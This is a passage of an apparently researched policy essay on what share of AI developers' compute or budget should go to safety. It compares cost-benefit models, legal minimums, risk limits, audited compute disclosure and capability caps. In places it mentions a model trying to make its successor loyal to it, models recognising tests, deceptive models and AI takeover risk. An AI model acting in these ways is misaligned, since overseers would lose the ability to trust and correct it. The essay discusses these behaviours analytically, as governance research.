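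Another objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes Jones's paper, and a commenter there pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or one two-thousandth of $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following the ordinary practice of American cost-benefit analysis, which is more likely to persuade people in government. The reply is fair, but it's also true that the $10 million is the most that saving a life should cost, while the $5,000 is the price of one way to do it. The low price is a good reason to fund the charities first if money is limited, but it doesn't show that AI safety costs more than it is worth.

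In Jones's central case, the first dollars spent on AI safety reduce each American's risk of death at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points for each year's GDP spent (about $86,000 per American). At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $35,000 per person, so each dollar would return about 40 cents in benefits. Saving one American life would therefore cost roughly $25 million, more than the $10 million it is valued at.

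This is hard to reconcile with an optimal spending level of 16 percent of GDP. The equations in Jones's slides appear to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of it as a cost. If so, the percentages in the table are too high. There is still a case for heavy spending. If the initial risk is 5 percent, the survey's median, the first dollar returns about $2 instead of 40 cents. And if we count all 8 billion people the spending would protect, the price in the central case falls to roughly $1 million per life.

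### Objections to the assumed effect of spending

The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the value of a life, but there is far less evidence about it. Regulators have decades of data on what people pay to avoid danger, but nobody has data on how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. Jones assumes the effect could be anything from almost nothing to almost complete, with every value equally likely. That is a reasonable way to show uncertainty, but the average of 8 percent depends on it. Giving small effects more weight would lower the average and make more of the simulations end at zero.

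The field also couldn't use nearly this much money soon. At $2 million per researcher, the cost assumed earlier for Larkfield, $310 billion a year would pay for 155,000 people, while the estimates for two areas of interpretability add up to a few hundred. Much of the money would have to go to something other than research. In the Covid comparison, most of the 4 percent was output that people gave up, not money they spent on medicine, and AI developers could likewise give up output by slowing down. Jones lists this among the possible strategies, along with concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research.

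In Jones's framework, slowing AI down also does harm, and the harm grows with the number of lives AI could save. In earlier work, he asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. Fairly cautious people would accept 2 percent at most, because they gain little from becoming even richer. But if AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, they would accept about 25 percent.

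Current spending is tiny by comparison, although some figures understate it. Impatient_Longtermist put worldwide AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, and concluded that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more. That spending estimate is now out of date. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its registration statement, as cited by Gan. If half of that went to R&D, and safety used 6 percent of the R&D compute, as Anthropic measured in July, its safety compute cost about $170 million in three months.

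Jones's total of $310 billion is the cost to a whole country and almost 39 times Larkfield's R&D budget, so a developer can't use it to work out what share of its own budget to spend on safety. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research, which would make developers pay without requiring each of them to run a programme of that size.

### Gan's model of dividing compute

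Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from a developer's compute instead of a country's income. Gan's model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, customers 45 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months. The risk that people permanently lose control of AI grows with the time spent at each level of capability and with every step to a higher one, and knowledge from safety research reduces all later risk.

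In Gan's analysis, a regulator decides how much service customers can lose, then looks for the division of compute that leaves the lowest chance of catastrophe. Gan doesn't assess how much loss is worthwhile. In the main case, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services, or about two months' worth. If the safety share stays constant over time, that loss allows it to be 14.8 percent of compute instead of 5 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent. If the developer does most of its safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss of service. The safety share then starts at more than a third of compute and is back to 5 percent halfway through. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and diverting compute early takes less from customers because the models they miss are still relatively weak.

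Larger sacrifices lead to very different shares:

| Services customers give up | Safety share if constant | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance if safety work comes early | Chance if capability research also slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% | 50–51% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% | 36% | 28–34% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% | 30% | 15–21% |

Even for one developer facing one set of dangers, the best share depends on what people are willing to give up, which the regulator has to decide. The last column also shows that slowing capability research becomes more valuable as the sacrifice grows. It adds less than one percentage point in the first row but cuts the remaining risk by roughly 30 to 50 percent in the third. The ranges depend on whether customers can use the compute that becomes available once capability research ends. If they can, they lose more when the research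 finishes late, and it is usually better to take the first units of safety compute from customers. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. In the model, if research had a share that high, taking compute from capability research would require less sacrifice, although the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's internal use.

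The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range, not as an estimate of the real risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the early safety programme lowers it to 14 percent. Both results assume that safety research works fairly well, because Gan set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40. If the pause would cut it only to 50 percent, the early programme leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 51. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. In one test where the danger continued, the chance of catastrophe under the constant-share policy was above 99 percent.

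### Share or amount

One of Gan's assumptions matters especially for anyone who wants to set a safety share. In the model, safety research progresses according to the percentage of compute it receives, not the amount:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

A developer that devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety learns at a speed of 1. Half of that speed requires no dedicated compute, for example because the developer learns from watching its models in use. Raising the share to 10 percent increases the speed by about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8 percent increases it by 36 percent. But if the developer keeps its share at 5 percent while its total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, it learns no faster at the end than at the beginning, even though its safety teams have eight times as much compute.

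If growth cuts safety's share from 6 percent to 4, as in the earlier example where safety doubled and the total tripled, Gan's formula implies that the developer learns about 10 percent more slowly than before. If learning depended on the amount of compute instead of the share, the developer would learn faster.

Each assumption suits some kinds of work. Experiments on the newest models become more expensive as the models grow, so a safety team may need a constant share just to keep running the same number of them. But theoretical research needs hardly any compute, and Anthropic's April experiment with AI agents was cheap partly because it used very small models. A larger company does not need to spend more on either just because it is larger.

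Gan tried versions of the model in which the amount of compute used for safety work matters as well as its share. The best constant policy barely changed, as long as safety work didn't also make models more capable. One of the reasons for doing safety work early became weaker, because waiting gives researchers more compute. However, the model can't be evidence that regulators should measure safety by its share of compute, because the main version assumes that the share determines safety.

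## A spending share as a target, a legal minimum or a disclosure

How precise a safety spending share needs to be depends on how it is used. Some people who quote a share for AI developers want companies to adopt it as a voluntary target, and others want governments to make it a legal minimum. Developers could also publish their share so that outsiders can follow it, or the figure could be used to trigger a closer inspection of a company.

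### What each use requires of the number

A badly chosen percentage does much more damage as a legal minimum than as a voluntary target or a trigger for inspection. Calder, the invented developer with a cheap training method that works, spends 5 percent of its $10 billion R&D budget on safety. If the law set a minimum of 25 percent, Calder would have to spend another $2 billion a year for no good reason. If 25 percent were a voluntary target, Calder could decline to meet it and explain why. If regulators inspected every developer below 25 percent, Calder might lose a few weeks showing that its method works.

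| Use | Does the level have to be right? | What the definition has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary target | Roughly | Let outsiders tell whether a company has met it |
| Legal minimum | Yes, for every company the law covers | Hold up in court |
| Published figure | There is no level to set | Stay the same over time, and preferably across companies |
| Trigger for inspection | Roughly, since an inspection can correct a false alarm | Make it hard to avoid inspection by relabelling work |

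This trigger would also miss some companies that need inspection. Fenwick would never set it off because it spends 40 percent, yet it still has no working method and its models are more dangerous than Calder's. Inspectors would need other triggers too, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's capabilities.

### NATO's 2 percent

NATO's defence target is probably the best-known spending share in politics. In 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea, the alliance's leaders agreed that members spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence would aim to move towards that level within a decade. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met the target at the time. Progress was slow until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet it.

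It is hard to know how much of this the target caused, since Russia had given governments an obvious reason to rearm and the United States was pressing them to. The target probably made that pressure more effective, because NATO publishes each member's share under a common definition and anyone could see who was falling short.

Governments also found ways to raise their reported share without buying more defence. When Britain risked falling below 2 percent in 2015, its government began counting items it had previously left out, including war pensions. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that NATO's rules allowed this, but that Britain would otherwise have missed the target. In 2025 the allies agreed to aim for 5 percent by 2035, with up to 1.5 percentage points for related spending such as infrastructure. Italian politicians soon suggested counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge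 to Sicily.

Even honestly reported defence spending is a weak indicator of military strength. Greece met NATO's target of 2 percent of GDP in 2014 despite deep cuts to its defence budget, partly because its economy had also shrunk, and most of the money went to personnel. Denmark spent well under 2 percent but sent troops to some of the hardest fighting in Afghanistan. NATO partly addresses this problem with a second guideline, that a fifth of defence spending should go to major equipment. Jan Techau, then director of the think tank Carnegie Europe, argued in 2015 that 2 percent was a poor measure of military capability but a useful political tool.

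A one-third target for AI safety could be useful in the same way, by giving people a question to keep asking. But NATO already had a common definition of defence spending and annual figures for it when its leaders made the 2014 pledge, and AI developers have neither for safety spending.

### A legal minimum for health insurers

Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or 85 percent for large employers' plans, and to refund the difference if they fall short. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $75 in claims can comply by cutting premiums to $93.75 or by letting claims rise to $80.

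The economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found that insurers' claims costs rose almost one for one with their distance below the minimum, by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums didn't change. The law was meant to make insurance cheaper, but these insurers met the minimum by spending more on claims.

A developer could respond to a safety minimum in the same way. Larkfield would need to spend an extra $1.4 billion a year on safety to reach 25 percent, and it could make up some of that by repeating tests more often than is useful or running them on its most expensive chips. An insurer at least has a hospital bill for each claim, but developers do most AI safety work in-house and would have no outside bill for it.

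### Judging the result instead

The main alternative is to limit the risk and let developers spend whatever they need to meet the limit. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set a maximum for each kind of risk and that developers show they are below it. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A developer would have to present a safety case with evidence about what its model does, how the model works internally and how the company trained it, as well as evidence about the company's security and emergency plans.

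The AI Futures Project suggests a much looser limit, an average risk of about 1 percent per company per month that AI irreversibly takes over. The group calls this limit "enormously high". Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. That is close to the 40 percent that the group uses as an example of what the United States could achieve acting alone.

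A limit on risk rewards precautions that a spending share would miss. If a developer catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the most useful response is to stop using that model, which might add nothing to the safety budget. A developer might also choose a less efficient design because it makes the model's reasoning easier for people to follow. That could be very expensive, but an accountant would probably record it as ordinary R&D.

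### When the tests don't exist

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. A developer relying on trials alone would need about 300,000 without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful when models can recognise a test.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence they want requires new research. For example, they suggest giving a developer 100 models that all behave identically, some of them deceptive, and asking it to find the deceptive ones by examining their internals. But they wrote in 2024 that interpretability had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that nobody knew how to guarantee that powerful models report their beliefs accurately. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's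 evidence on misalignment suggests the problem remains serious.

The best argument for using an input measure for now is that auditors can already count chips and salaries, and a minimum share could pay for the research that would make better safety cases possible. The AI Futures Project favours something similar, with simple rules first and limits on risk once assessors are ready. It also worries that limits on risk would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low while neglecting long-term alignment research, which a minimum share would fund directly.

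If a developer can't show that a model is safe enough, a regulator could refuse to let the company build or release it. Applied strictly today, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of loss of control would probably stop frontier development, which some people would welcome. A government unwilling to go that far would be tempted to accept weak evidence, and companies would press the assessors to do the same. An honest count of compute could then be more informative than a risk estimate that nobody believes.

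### What European and Californian rules say about resources

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier AI sets a spending share. Under Measure 8.2 of the European code (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), the management of companies that sign it must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing risk. Those resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

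The measure lists staff, money, computing resources, and access to information and knowledge. The code treats such lists as minimums, so a company can't comply by hiring a safety team and giving it no compute. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing these risks. Because the right amount depends on the danger, this is closer to the British rules for hazardous plants than to a fixed share, and Larkfield might comply with a safety share of 4 percent or fall short with a share of 40 percent.

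"Appropriate" is hard to enforce without agreement on how much is enough. However, signatories must keep track of their key decisions about managing risk and give the EU's AI Office evidence of them on request. The office could presumably ask how a company set its safety budget, which would make the code a basis for closer inspection.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

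The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. Spending is not one of them. The closest is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which a company could hardly put in place without staff. The legislature also says in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this isn't one of the ten subjects.

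The law could still make a published share more trustworthy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to spend 20 percent on preventing catastrophe, while knowingly counting ordinary product work in that figure, could be breaking the law. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Larkfield would save $1.4 billion a year by claiming to spend 25 percent while still spending 7.5 percent.

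### Audited disclosure of compute

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute allocations through the framework that California already requires, and later through financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish it with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

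Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample included none of it would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 55 percent. The sample would therefore be likely to reveal large-scale relabelling, if readers can recognise capabilities work from a description.

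Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on compute that auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore need an inventory of the company's chips as well as its records of how it used them. They also need the inventory to check compliance with many rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company required to monitor its AI agents could switch the monitoring off on hidden machines.

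Disclosure is the least demanding of the four uses because nobody has to agree on the right share first. Dean and Larsen admit that executives could lie, or that their staff could deceive them. But they expect a chief executive who has to sign the disclosure to check it carefully, which would improve on OpenAI's unclear 2023 pledge.

### A cap on capabilities

The second part of Dean and Larsen's proposal is to limit capabilities R&D, for example to 15 percent of a company's compute. A company can comply with either this cap or a safety minimum while doing nothing towards the aim of the other. In their invented breakdown, capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of compute, or 66 percent when it includes customer conversations that the company later trains on. Customers get 19 percent in all, and non-capabilities R&D, which includes safety research, gets 4 percent. The company could meet a 15 percent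 safety minimum by taking 11 points from customers, without cutting capabilities research. If capabilities R&D were capped at 15 percent instead, the company could give the other 51 points to customers and leave safety research at 4 percent.

The cap also makes projects easier to classify. Auditors only have to decide whether a project makes models more capable, and can count doubtful cases as capabilities work. With a safety minimum, they have to decide whether a project is really about safety. The AI Futures Project would avoid that question by making companies publish the work, but a company might then keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, which it considers tolerable even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the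 arrangement was producing useful safety research.

Gan's model offers a way to check whether a 15 percent cap could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, as Dean and Larsen estimate. In the model, the speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it receives:

speed after the cap ÷ speed before = √(15 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.48

Research would at first slow to about half its previous speed. But total compute in the model doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year, so after 13 months a capped developer would have as much research compute as it had before the cap. A milestone 18 months away at full speed would arrive about 9 months late, and one three years away about 12 months late. The delay would never exceed 13 months, however long the cap lasted. To gain more time, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or slow the growth of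 total compute.

The cap could have a larger effect if AI systems do much of the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and R&D compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, the same cut would again leave research at about half speed. But AI agents also run on compute, so a cap that covers them would reduce labour too. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent, and argues that the lower figure strengthens the case for limiting R&D compute.

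### Objections to the cap

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. For instance, a company could use another developer's model for AI research as an ordinary paying customer. That work would appear in the other developer's accounts as serving customers.

A constant cap may also slow research at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time from a cap to come while models are still relatively weak, but time would be worth more later, when moving quickly is more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. An alternative is a deployment lag, which would let a company use only models that are at least, say, nine months old for AI R&D. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates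 caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and describes a combination as ideal because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

Slower research isn't always safer either. In Gan's model, slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of the current one. If existing models are already risky and safety research is making little progress, a delay could do more harm than good.

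Many people also fear that a cap would let China overtake the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) answers that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies used 15 percent of theirs for capabilities and Chinese companies used 66 percent, the American total would still be about twice as large. But Parrack puts a leading American developer's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, so at those shares the American company would have about a fifth less for capabilities research. The Chinese company would still start from behind, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped completely. The United States therefore looks able to sustain a cap for about a year, but a much longer one would probably require American companies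 to pool their compute or China to slow down too.

The cap would also delay the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, whether or not the danger is real. IFP, an American think tank, would therefore move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a risk threshold experts had set in advance. The freed compute and staff could go to customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences. This trigger depends on how dangerous the research has become, not on how much a company spends on safety. It also brings back the need for reliable tests, since someone has to notice when the research crosses the threshold.
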